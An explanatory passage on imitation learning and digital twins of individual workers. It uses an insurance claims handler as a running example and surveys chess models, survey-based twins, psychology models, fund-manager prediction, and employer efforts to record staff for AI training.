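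The method is easier to apply when the expert is another model, which can answer questions without getting tired. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained small language models to fix bugs in real software, a task that can take many rounds of searching, editing and testing. In each round, either the small model or a larger teacher model was chosen at random to act, and the teacher always supplied the action it would have taken. The teacher acted less often as training went on. The two small models solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the problems in a standard test, nearly four percentage points more than the best alternative method achieved with the same models. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) explains that such systems drift easily because everything a language model has written and done so far is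 part of what it reads before its next action.

#### Later work on the bounds

The square is not inevitable. Foster and colleagues proved that a copy trained with the logarithmic objective above falls short of the expert by at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. R is the most that a whole task can gain or lose, n is the number of recorded tasks, and |Π| is the number of different policies the model could end up with. The length of the task does not appear. If every step counts separately, R grows with T, and so does the bound, but in proportion to T and not to its square. The logarithmic objective helps because it fits whole sequences of actions, and so limits the chance that the copy departs from the expert anywhere in a task. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copies did no worse as the tasks got longer.

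The proof assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that the model can match her exactly, and that it uses the same internal numbers at every step. Only the last assumption is easy to meet. Foster and colleagues show that if the expert's choices vary, the number of records needed can again grow with the square of the length when every step counts. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi and Block (2025) drop the assumption that the model can match the expert, and find that errors then do build up with length for any method that learns by predicting the next step.

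The expert's slips cause a further problem. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that has to match what an expert would do without her random errors. If the learner has only fixed records, the data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the task. If the handler slips on 5% of steps, about 36% of her 20-step claims contain no slips, but only 0.6% of her 100-step claims do. Asking her what she would do in the situations the copy reaches avoids the exponential growth. An insurer that wanted an exact copy, slips included, would not have this problem, but insurers probably don't want the slips.

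### What makes a job easy to copy

These results explain why some jobs suit imitation much better than others. Errors have less time to compound in short tasks. At the same error rate of 0.001, the worst-case bound falls from 10 mistakes over 100 steps to 0.1 over 10 steps, which equals the bound for a 100-step task in which no mistake leads to others.

A job with few kinds of situations is also easier to imitate, because the records are more likely to include whatever comes up. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots and other physical systems, stresses that a copy can predict the recorded actions very well and still fail at the job if the records don't cover the situations it meets.

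Quick feedback lets a person correct a mistake before the copy does further work that depends on it. This can happen when a payment goes to the wrong account and the claimant calls the next morning. But if the copy undervalues an injury, the lawsuit may not arrive until two years later, after the copy has undervalued hundreds more.

The records have to show what the person did, and the choices should preferably come from a list. In theory, choices such as paying, refusing or asking for another estimate are easier to imitate than steering a robot arm, which involves infinitely many possible positions or forces. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of such physical tasks. Errors tend to be much smaller when the choices are separate, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield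 Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025).

The handler's work varies widely on all these counts. A claim for a cracked windscreen may take three decisions, all recorded, and any mistake shows up within days. A house fire claim takes months, involves builders, police and a distressed family, and may be unlike any other.

### Chess, where the record is complete

Chess meets nearly all these conditions. A game has fixed rules, both players can see the whole board, and websites store every move of billions of games. Researchers can therefore measure how much data it takes to imitate one player, and how much more closely the imitation matches that player than a model of the average player does.

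The model of the average player is Maia, a chess program introduced in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020). Maia predicts the move that a person of a given strength would make, whereas ordinary chess engines look for the best move. It has nine versions, each trained on games by players at one rating level on the website Lichess.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues started from the version of Maia for the strongest of these levels and continued training it separately on each of 400 players. They compared each resulting model with the version of Maia nearest to the player's strength. They measured move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's first choice is the move the player made, and left out the first ten moves of each game, counting both sides, because players repeat their openings.

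The personal models did better, but only for people who had played at least 5,000 games. With 1,000 games, further training made the predictions worse, probably because the model memorised chance patterns in a small sample. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, estimate that playing 5,000 games takes about 1,000 hours, and that fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many.

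Maia4All needs only about 20 games from a new player. It first trains a newer program, Maia-2, on "prototype" players who have long records and are spread evenly across skill levels. Each prototype gets a vector of numbers, much like the style vectors of Omi and colleagues. A separate network then identifies which prototypes the new player most resembles, and the program uses a weighted average of their vectors as the player's starting vector. It then adjusts only that vector, not the shared model.

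| Study | Games by the player | Average-player model | Personal model | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McIlroy-Young and colleagues | 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% | −3.0 |
| | 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% | +1.8 |
| | 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% | +2.8 |
| | 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% | +5.2 |
| Tang and colleagues | 20 | 51.5% | 53.2% | +1.8 |
| | 500 | 51.5% | 53.7% | +2.2 |

The two studies tested different players, so the gains, which were calculated from unrounded figures, are more comparable than the accuracies. Tang and colleagues' method gained as much accuracy from 20 games as the earlier method did from 5,000. But 25 times as much data added less than half a point, and nobody has yet matched the five-point gain without tens of thousands of games.

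A chess game supplies about 40 positions, so the handler's 46,000 decisions correspond to some 1,150 games. Her whole ten-year record might be too small for the older method, but it would be ample for the newer one, provided that the insurer also had records from many other handlers to serve as prototypes. It is uncertain whether the comparison holds outside chess. Tang and colleagues tried the same two-stage training on a language model imitating individual authors, and it reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the next word, only from about 16.8 to 16.5.

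#### How much of a player is personal

No model could reach 100% accuracy because, as *Maia-2* (2024) points out, the same player doesn't always choose the same move in the same position. An accuracy of 53% is therefore better than it sounds. Omi and colleagues found that accuracy ranged from 45% to 69% depending on the player, so some people are much easier to predict than others.

A small part of each decision is personal. Given 100 games by an unknown player, McIlroy-Young and colleagues identified the player from among 400 with 98% accuracy by checking whose model predicted the moves best. An advantage of five percentage points in prediction accuracy is enough because over 3,000 moves it adds up to 150 extra correct predictions, far more than chance would produce.

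When the researchers used only blunders, they identified the player correctly 99% of the time. A player's mistakes are evidently at least as characteristic as his good moves, and the personal models reproduce them. That makes the models attractive to a chess coach, but an insurer that imitated a claims handler this way would be paying to preserve the handler's bad habits.

The best players have proved harder to copy. McIlroy-Young and colleagues got little improvement in early attempts on grandmasters. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, fitted vectors to 16 famous twentieth-century players, including Fischer and Kasparov, and raised average move-matching accuracy only from 45.0% to 45.5%. They argue that matching single moves is too narrow a test of style, and propose comparing the overall pattern of the player's moves with the model's.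 On that measure, fitting a vector brought the model noticeably closer to the player. Adding search brought it closer still, even though the model then matched far fewer individual moves. The researchers warn that part of the gain from search may come from how the measure smooths the data.

*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) tested whether a strong engine's analysis of the position and knowledge of who is playing help to predict a top chess player's moves. For players rated above 3000 in fast games, the engine's analysis raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%, and knowing the individual added another 0.2 percentage points. Only 105 people are in that group, and a different way of representing individuals might do better. Still, making a model of typical strong players better at chess improved its predictions much more than telling it who was playing. Similarly, an excellent claims handler's decisions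 may be predictable mainly because they are correct.

Better general models have also helped. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that Maia-3, which models the average player at each skill level, correctly predicts 57.1% of moves. The 2020 method reached a similar 58.0% for individual players with 40,000 games, though the two were tested on different games.

Chess can also be used to test whether copies of people interact as the originals do. In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) modelled eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen, using only their games against players outside the group. He then had the models play each other and compared the results with 1,609 real games between the eight. One method of adapting the models came closer to the real pattern of wins, draws and losses, while another came closer to the openings the players chose. With the second method, Hanna checked all 40,320 ways of matching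 the eight models to the eight players, and the correct match fitted the openings best. The copies therefore reproduced some, though far from all, of how each pair plays together. The handler's negotiations with a lawyer she has known for years would be much harder to imitate, because their history affects what both of them say.

### Mimetic models

In *Mimetic Models*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022) coined the term "mimetic model" for systems like the personal versions of Maia and examined the ethics of using them. They define a mimetic model as an algorithm that is trained on data from a specific individual in some domain and can predict and simulate that person's behaviour in new situations. This definition would include a working copy of the claims handler. Because a mimetic model has to produce new behaviour and respond to whatever it meets, the definition excludes recommendation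 systems, which only predict what someone will like, and most deepfake videos, which play the same way for everybody.

The definition involves four roles. The *target* is the person the model imitates, the *creator* builds the model, the *operator* uses it, and the *interactor* deals with it. In the insurer's case, the handler is the target, a software company might be the creator, the insurer is the operator, and the claimant is the interactor. Much of the ethical difficulty arises because these are different parties. The handler may not have agreed to be copied and may receive nothing for the copy's work. If the copy is rude to a claimant who knows whom it imitates, the handler's reputation may suffer for something she never said.

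An operator can use a mimetic model as an end in itself, for example to do the target's work. People can also make models of themselves, to answer more email than they have time for. A less obvious use is as a means of preparing to deal with the target. A chess player can practise against a copy of next week's opponent, take moves back and look for weaknesses. Similarly, a lawyer who obtained a copy of the handler could try a thousand opening demands on it before making a real one. The lawyer would then know how the handler was likely to respond, and the handler might not know why.

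### What the files leave out

A chess position contains almost everything that a player has to go on. Adding earlier positions still improved Maia-3's predictions, because players follow plans that a single position doesn't show. Claims files leave out far more, and some of the gaps would remain however many files the insurer had.

A claims handler might pay one of two claims with identical paperwork and refuse the other because the claimant hesitated on the telephone when she asked where the car had been parked. The file would record only that she called. From the files alone, a model could do no better than give each decision a probability of one half, even with ten thousand similar pairs. Sriraman and colleagues mention the same problem in robotics, where a human demonstrator can often sense more than the robot that learns from her.

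The files also seldom give her real reasons. Suppose she distrusts a garage and checks its invoices closely. If most of its customers live in one district, a model could predict her decisions well by selecting people from that district for closer checks. That would be unfair to everyone else who lives there, and it would stop working as soon as the garage moved. Asking her to write down her reasons would help, although people can't always say why they noticed something.

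Rejected options are missing for a different reason, which is that no complete list exists of what a handler could have done with a claim. The file shows that she offered $4,200, but not that she first thought of $5,000 or decided the house was too far away to visit. In chess, the rules supply such a list, and few of the moves on it are plausible. Carlson found that the move played was among the model's 16 most likely candidates in 99.7% of decisions by players rated above 3000.

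Rare cases are less of a problem when they are made of familiar parts. By the thirtieth move, counting both sides, only 0.02% of the chess positions in the tests had also appeared in training, yet the personal models kept their advantage to the end of the game because the pieces still moved in the same way. A burst pipe in an unusual building may also combine familiar parts, but a town's first flood brings unfamiliar ones, such as different policy clauses, contractors nobody has used before and new kinds of fraud. Her ten years of files contain about five examples of something that comes up once in every 10,000 decisions.

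Some of what she knows isn't recorded in any file, such as which repair shop answers the phone on a Friday, or which manager will approve an exception if she asks in person. Engineers could interview her, record her calls or have her explain her decisions as she makes them. All of these require her cooperation, and she may reasonably ask what will happen to her job afterward.

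## How closely imitations match the people they copy

Most tests of digital twins use surveys, because few other activities leave as complete a record as online chess. Surveys are also cheap, and the same people can take them twice. The twins' measured accuracy depends heavily on how researchers score them.

### What a score of 85% means

Suppose the claims handler answers 100 multiple-choice questions, answers them again two weeks later, and gives the same answer to 80 of them. A twin that has not seen these answers matches 68 of her original ones, so its raw accuracy is 68%. Researchers often divide this by her own consistency to get a normalised accuracy:

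68% / 80% = 85%

The reasoning is that nobody should expect a model to predict her better than she can repeat herself.

In the best-known twin study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person would. The first version of the study reported a normalised accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this is not a raw rate of agreement. The figure also covers only recorded answers, so it doesn't show whether a close friend would accept the twin or how long the resemblance would last.

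A model can get a high normalised score without knowing anything about the individual. If the most common answer in the population happens to match 60 of the handler's 100 answers, a program that always gives the most common answer has a normalised accuracy of 60/80, or 75%. A fairer scale starts from that program:

(twin − average person) / (own consistency − average person) = (68 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 40%

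The twin that scored 85% has covered only 40% of the distance between the average person and the handler.

A model's accuracy can also exceed the person's own consistency. If someone answers "yes" to a question nine times in ten, at random, two of her answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A model that always says "yes" will be right 90% of the time, so its normalised accuracy will be about 110% (90 ÷ 82).

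### What one person's data adds

Park and colleagues have since revised their study, using a newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5, and more baselines. Always choosing the sample's most common answer matched 59.3% of people's answers on the General Social Survey. Telling the model a person's age, race, politics and similar facts barely improved on that. Giving it an interview with the person raised accuracy to 69.4%, and adding the person's other survey answers raised it to 72.8%. People matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. The best imitation therefore has a normalised accuracy of 92% (72.8 divided by 79.5), and closes two-thirds of the gap between choosing the most common answer and matching people as well as they match themselves.

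Some of the gain comes from answers that people had already stated or implied. The researchers removed survey questions that duplicated interview questions, but people still stated the answers to about one in ten scored questions in their interviews and gave grounds for inferring about four in ten. For example, the model can guess that someone who mentions being a full-time student has no supervisor at work. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1%.

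The researchers also trained a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions. It reached 75.2%, the best result in the study, when given interviews and surveys, but only 62.2% when given demographic facts alone. Training on other people's answers evidently did not replace information about the individual.

The twins were much less accurate at predicting what participants did in games played for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Interviews and surveys did not improve these predictions, and predicting the average choice for everyone was about as accurate as using the twins.

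Columbia University researchers have run the largest public tests. For *Twin-2K-500* (2025), Toubia, Gui and colleagues asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over four sessions, covering personality, reasoning, money and politics. They built a "twin" to imitate each person from most of the answers and tested it on the rest. The twins' accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 81.7% for people answering the same questions again, so the twins reached about 88% of the human score. Random guessing scored 59.2%, or 72% of the human score.

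The Columbia group then invited the same people back for 19 new studies that measured 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that twins given all of a person's earlier answers were no more accurate than twins given only 14 demographic facts. Accuracy measures how close a prediction is to the person's answer, so predicting 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83 out of 1.

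*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on people's behaviour rather than their answers, using three months of records from 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese app for watching videos and shopping. The models had to predict what each user would do next, such as liking a video, buying something or complaining to customer service. The researchers then removed the user's history, or replaced it with somebody else's.

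| Test | No personal data | Demographic facts | Person's own data | Person repeating the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues: survey answers matched | 59.3% | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Park and colleagues: error in money games (lower is better) | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Peng and colleagues: accuracy in new studies | 0.734 | 0.746 | 0.748 | – |
| Peng and colleagues: correlation in new studies | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.20 | – |
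| Chen and colleagues: predicting actions in an app | – | 0.52 | 0.67 | – |

The last row shows the probability that the model ranks a case in which the user acted above one in which the user did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With another person's history, the same model scored 0.49. It had just as much text in both conditions, so its higher score with the user's own history must come from the text being about the right person. An insurer could run the same test on the handler's twin by giving it a colleague's files.

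#### Why the results disagree

Accuracy and correlation measure different things, which explains why Peng and colleagues found that personal data improved only correlation. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Twins that know only their backgrounds might answer 3 for both, while twins with full data might answer 3 and 5. All four predictions are off by one point, but only the twins with full data rank the two people correctly. A correlation of 0.20 is still low, about the same as the correlation between height and intelligence.

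The correlation also depends on whether answers are compared across people or across questions. Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and checked whether differences between the twins' answers matched differences between the people's. The original interview study took one person at a time and compared answers across questions, which produces much higher correlations. A twin can score well on that measure just by giving popular answers.

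Park's twins probably did better than Peng's because their test more closely resembled their data. They read about people's lives and opinions and then answered questions on the same subjects. Peng's twins, at Columbia, had to apply old answers to new situations, as Park's did in the money games, where personal data also didn't help. A better language model might explain some of the difference, but the Columbia group tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and never got a correlation above 0.232. If the resemblance between test and data does explain the results, the handler's files should improve predictions of how the handler will treat next month's dented cars much more than predictions of how they will treat the town's first flood.

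Short personal descriptions seem to add even less. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested models on psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. Adding age, education, diagnoses and questionnaire answers to the prompt made almost no difference to predictions of an individual's choices. But the models could already see the person's earlier choices in the experiment, which may have contained much of the useful information. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar problem when models estimated personality from people's writing. Many models had a low average error because their estimates stayed close to typical values, and only a few cases, mostly with GPT-4, showed convincing signs of detecting what distinguished one person from another.

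### Centaur, a model of people in general

Centaur is a model designed to predict human choices across many kinds of experiment. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They built it by further training Llama 3.1, an open language model, on more than ten million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. They kept a tenth of the participants out of the training for testing.

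Centaur takes a participant's choices so far and assigns a probability to each option for the next one. On the test participants, its average score was equivalent to assigning a 64% probability to the option the person chose. The equivalent figures were 56% for the original Llama and 57% for models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments. Centaur also kept an advantage when the researchers replaced an experiment's story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and when they used logic problems, a subject they had left out of the training.

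These results concern people in general. Centaur has no long history of any individual, and it did worse than GPT-4.1 when Peng and colleagues used it as the basis for their twins. A model that predicts strangers well may therefore not be the best starting point for copying a particular person.

#### Predicting a choice and making the next one

A program that predicts a person's choices well may still behave unlike that person when it acts by itself. In a game with two slot machines, where the better machine becomes the worse one halfway through, most players keep choosing the machine that pays until the change, then switch after a few losses. A simple program that predicts "the same as last time" will be right on nearly every turn because it is given the player's real choices, but if it plays alone, it will choose one machine forever.

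Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found that Centaur has a milder form of this problem. When it played the slot-machine game using its own earlier choices, it never switched in some runs, and on average it adapted less than the original Llama, although Llama had been worse at predicting. The comparison data for this game came from a standard mathematical model of learning, not real players.

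The two groups of researchers reached different conclusions about a second game, in which people explore unfamiliar options more when they have many turns left to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur, playing alone, earned about as many points as people and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues found that it did not change its behaviour with the number of turns left as people do, so a model can match people's average score without matching their pattern of choices.

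Mistakes could compound in the same way when the handler's twin runs by itself, so engineers should also test it on whole claims without using her real choices to correct it.

#### Old patterns and new instructions

Centaur also relies on patterns that have little to do with the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from four experiments, or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised psychological models. It did better with the correct instructions, so they had some effect, but it could apparently predict many of the choices from regularities in the sequence of answers.

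For an insurer, a new policy wording is a new instruction. A twin that mostly follows patterns in old files might keep paying claims that the new wording excludes.

Other objections concern Centaur as a theory of the mind. Science (2025) reported that critics had found it could recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman speed. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour without cognition. That makes Centaur an imitation system, not an emulation. This may disappoint psychologists, but few employers would mind if an imitation of a claims handler remembered policy numbers perfectly.

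### Too average and too reasonable

Twins tend to vary less than the people they copy. In the Columbia studies, twins' answers varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Chen and colleagues found the same in the behaviour of app users. For real users, the difference between two samples of one person's behaviour was about 0.29 times the difference between two people. For simulated users, the ratio was between 0.7 and 0.87, so they were hard to tell apart.

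When twins move away from the average, they often move towards a stereotype. The Columbia twins answered much more like twins given only demographic facts than like the people they copied. Richer data and newer models may be reducing this problem. In Park's revised study, twins given interviews and surveys matched the real person slightly more often than they matched a demographic stereotype.

Twins also know too much to match the people they copy. Toubia and colleagues suggested a high or low number before asking how many African countries belong to the United Nations. The suggestion influenced people's answers, but 98.8% of the twins correctly answered 54. They also asked whether participants would take a vaccine with a 5% risk of death to avoid a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of people refused, but only 4% of their twins did.

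Part of the cause may be the training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant. Binz and colleagues found that models were slightly worse at predicting human choices after this training than before it. In one family of models, the effect grew in newer versions, even as the versions without this training improved. Chen and colleagues saw a related bias in customer-service conversations, where simulated users were polite while real users were often angry and direct. A lawyer who practised against a twin of the handler with this bias might find it much easier to persuade than the handler herself.

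#### Longer histories and longer conversations

Chen and colleagues found that giving models more than about 32,000 tokens (pieces of words) of a user's past brought no consistent improvement, even though people's decisions often depend on old events. In a sample of 180 purchases and similar actions, more than 60% had causes from over three days earlier, and 82% involved more than one part of the app. One user searched for a phone brand, watched videos about it and bought something 12 days later. The best model in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.6 overall, compared with 56.1 for human readers who had the same records.

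There is less evidence about what happens when a twin runs for weeks. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) warned that simulated people's memories deteriorate in long runs and that their behaviour may become more uniform. Models have improved greatly since then, but *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour* (2026) still describes long-term consistency of judgement as a difficulty for twins of experts. The survey studies can't show whether twins drift over time, because each twin answers a question only once.

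The person being imitated also changes. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) tested twins of chief financial officers, built from public data and the officers' previous answers to a business survey. The twins predicted individual officers' new answers, including their optimism about their own firms. But they worked best with a history of the officers' own answers, and they had no access to information about pending orders or private boardroom discussions. A twin of this kind needs the real person to keep supplying information, so if the handler left the company, her twin would gradually go out of date.

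### The same choices or equally good work

Some digital twins copy a person's style very well. In *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, McGuinness (2025) used language models to write social media posts in the style of individual members, and the posts were largely indistinguishable from real ones. However, style is only one part of a job, and an insurer may not care whether its letters sound like the claims handler being imitated.

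*Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for professional work, distinguishes competence (the quality of the work) from personal fidelity (whose judgement the system represents). Two good analysts can reach different conclusions from the same records because they make different assumptions. An accurate imitation of one will then disagree with the other.

A match score is therefore a poor measure of quality. Suppose the handler makes the right decision on 90% of claims, each of which she must either pay or refuse, and her twin matches 85% of her decisions. If all the disagreements are on claims she got right, the twin is right only 75% of the time, and the insurer shouldn't use it. If the twin instead corrects all her mistakes and gets wrong another 5% of claims that she got right, it is right 95% of the time, which is better than the handler.

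In investment, researchers can see both people's decisions and how they turned out. Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026), in *Mimicking Finance*, trained models on mutual fund managers' past behaviour and correctly predicted the direction of 71% of their trades. The models did not predict the size of the trades, according to Finance News Network's *AI Exposes Active Fund Managers’ Predictable Trades*. How impressive 71% is depends partly on how accurate it would be to always predict the most common direction.

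Cohen and colleagues found that the most predictable managers did significantly worse than their peers, while the least predictable did much better. Within a single manager's portfolio, the investments that were harder to predict also performed better. Advisor Perspectives (2026) says the models learned the industry's "common playbook", such as how managers tend to react to market trends. The models had more trouble with the smaller share of decisions that departed from it, and Cohen thinks a manager's real skill lies in those decisions.

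Fund managers may be an extreme case, since an investment idea loses value when everybody has it. A correct decision about a cracked windscreen is just as valuable if every other claims handler would have made it. On routine claims like that, a handler may be predictable simply because she is right, as the best chess players seem to be. Her skill is more likely to show in claims her colleagues would have decided differently, and a twin has fewer examples of those to learn from.

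To know what it was getting, an insurer would need to score each system against both the handler's decisions and decisions that independent experts or later events had shown to be right. *Work Agents* recommends testing a twin on new cases, with the same information the person had, and comparing it with a professional AI system that merely knows the person's preferences. In the handler's case, that system could be a general model given the policy manual and a page of notes on how she likes to work. If it settled claims as well as the twin, only a buyer who specifically wanted her judgement would have a reason to train a twin on her ten years of files.

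## Imitation and general AI in paid work

An insurer that wants to automate its claims department could copy a role instead of a person, by training a system on many people in the same job to do what the good ones have in common. Researchers have had some success copying individuals in chess and surveys, but most systems in ordinary workplaces either copy a role or don't copy workers at all.

### An assistant that learned from good agents

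*Generative AI at Work*, by economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, is the best-known study of AI learning from workers. They followed customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who used text chat to answer small businesses' questions about a company's software. The company gave the agents an assistant built on GPT-3, a language model from 2020. It read each conversation and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. The developers had trained it on earlier conversations, labelled by outcome and by whether the agent was a top performer, so that it would favour replies that solved problems quickly.

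The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the economists could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't have it yet. The 2023 version of the study covered 5,179 agents, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on AI in business. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour on average, which the economists revised to 15% in the version published in 2025. New and less skilled agents improved by about a third, while the most experienced agents gained little.

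The most likely explanation is that the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents, who gained little because they already had those habits. Beginners also kept some of the improvement when the software was down, so they had apparently learned from the suggestions. AI may even hinder experts. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found signs that AI can disrupt how top agents work.

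An insurer could build a similar assistant from its handlers' files. Its suggestions to a new colleague would reflect the best handler's ten years of experience. But nobody could use it to find out what she in particular would do, because the training would blend her habits with those of the other good handlers. The support assistant likewise imitated a role, and it needed a general language model to do so.

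### Work that AI finishes alone

A person still sent every reply in that study. Call-centre companies now hope to automate much more of the work. TP, a global operator, aims to save €150–170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. The chief executive of another operator, TaskUs, has said that AI agents, which carry out many steps without asking for help, could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50%. TP's target and the TaskUs forecast don't show how many calls AI resolves alone today. Some employers have dismissed call-centre staff and rehired them soon after.

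AI companies have published more precise figures about their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, among delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share its agents finished unaided rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that researchers also changed which tasks they delegated. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better choices about what to hand over.

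The agents' success depended heavily on the type of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code for inference, which means running a finished model for its users.

Doubling an agent's success rate can more than quadruple the time it saves. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person redoes every failed task from scratch. At a success rate of 23%, the agent saves about 11 minutes per task on average. At 46%, it saves about 53 minutes. But if checking took the full three hours, even a perfect agent would save nothing. An insurer can check a windscreen claim in a minute, but a handler might have to repeat most of the investigation to check a decision about a suspicious fire.

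OpenAI's researchers evidently think the agents are worth having. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. In interviews, researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that came up, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

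Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a slightly different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. Anthropic estimates this share at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude supplied some of the ratings, so the estimate is less reliable than an outside measurement. Outside measurement is also becoming harder, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems.

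The figures show that general AI can finish many half-day tasks in a highly paid profession without imitating any particular person in it. They don't transfer directly to insurance, because software can often test whether a program works, but no test shows within an hour whether a claims handler judged a claimant correctly.

### Recording people at work

Employers have begun to record their staff in enough detail to imitate them individually. In April 2026 Meta announced a tool called the Model Capability Initiative, which logs employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train AI. The company said that agents for everyday computer tasks "need real examples of how people actually use them" and promised not to use the data for anything else. More than 1,500 people signed a petition against it. By June, Meta had told staff they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for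 an exemption, according to Toohey's (2026) summary of a BBC report, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*.

Such logs pair each situation (the screen) with an action (the next click), as behavioural cloning requires. An engineer could use them to build a model of one employee. But Meta's stated aim is to train agents that can use computers for anyone, so it needs examples from many people and has little use for one person's odd way of filling in a spreadsheet.

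Elon Musk's company xAI called its AI agents "human emulators", which sounds much closer to copying people, although the agents have nothing to do with emulating brains. Myers's *What Does the Future Hold After “Human Emulators”* describes them as following the steps a person takes in a task.

Most of what outsiders know about xAI's use of the agents comes from Sulaiman Ghori, a former engineer there who discussed them on a podcast in January 2026. He said that the agents appeared on the company's organisation chart, and that colleagues had mistaken an AI that reported to him for a person and asked why they weren't in that day. According to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s xAI Is Testing ‘Employees’ That Aren’t Human*, he also described an engineer who led a project with about 20 agents, and a plan to run up to a million emulators at once. His account suggests that xAI used the agents internally, but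 doesn't show how well they worked.

Ghori had worked on Macrohard, a project named as a joke about Microsoft. Musk made it one of xAI's four core areas in February, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). UC Today reported that Toby Pohlen, who led the project, wanted a "fully capable, real-time human emulator" that could do anything a person can do on a computer. Musk has described a design in which Grok, xAI's language model, directs an agent developed by Tesla. The agent interprets live video of the screen and operates the keyboard and mouse, according to MIT Sloan ME's *xAI and Tesla Launch “Macrohard,” a Playful Dig at Microsoft*.

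The project soon ran into trouble, and xAI has still only announced the million emulators. According to eWeek's *Elon Musk Unveils “Macrohard,” an AI Built to Replace Software Companies*, hundreds of contract workers had recorded their daily computer use to train the system, but xAI paused the recording after researchers reportedly found flaws in the model. Some of the work appeared to be moving to Tesla under the name Digital Optimus. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that Macrohard itself was on "pause" after Pohlen left within weeks of his appointment.

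Musk returned to the idea in August 2026, this time at SpaceX. According to Fortune, he told employees that the company would train Grok on the "sum total" of its information, including their work, and that they would be the AI's "parents". "Parents" is more accurate than "emulator", because a model trained on the work of thousands of people won't closely resemble any one of them.

### Twins of employees and executives

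A few companies sell copies of named employees. Viven, whose founders also started the recruitment-software company Eightfold, announced $35 million of funding in 2025. It builds a digital twin of each employee from their emails, messages and documents, so that colleagues can ask the twin questions when the employee is unavailable. The twin may spare the employee some interruptions, but it doesn't do their job.

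A twin can be useful in this way without imitating the claims handler's judgement. If a colleague asks which engineer inspected a flooded warehouse last year, the twin can find the answer by searching her email. A general model could not know the engineer's name without her data. Predicting how she would decide the next flood claim is much harder, and the tests of digital twins give little reason to trust the twin's answer.

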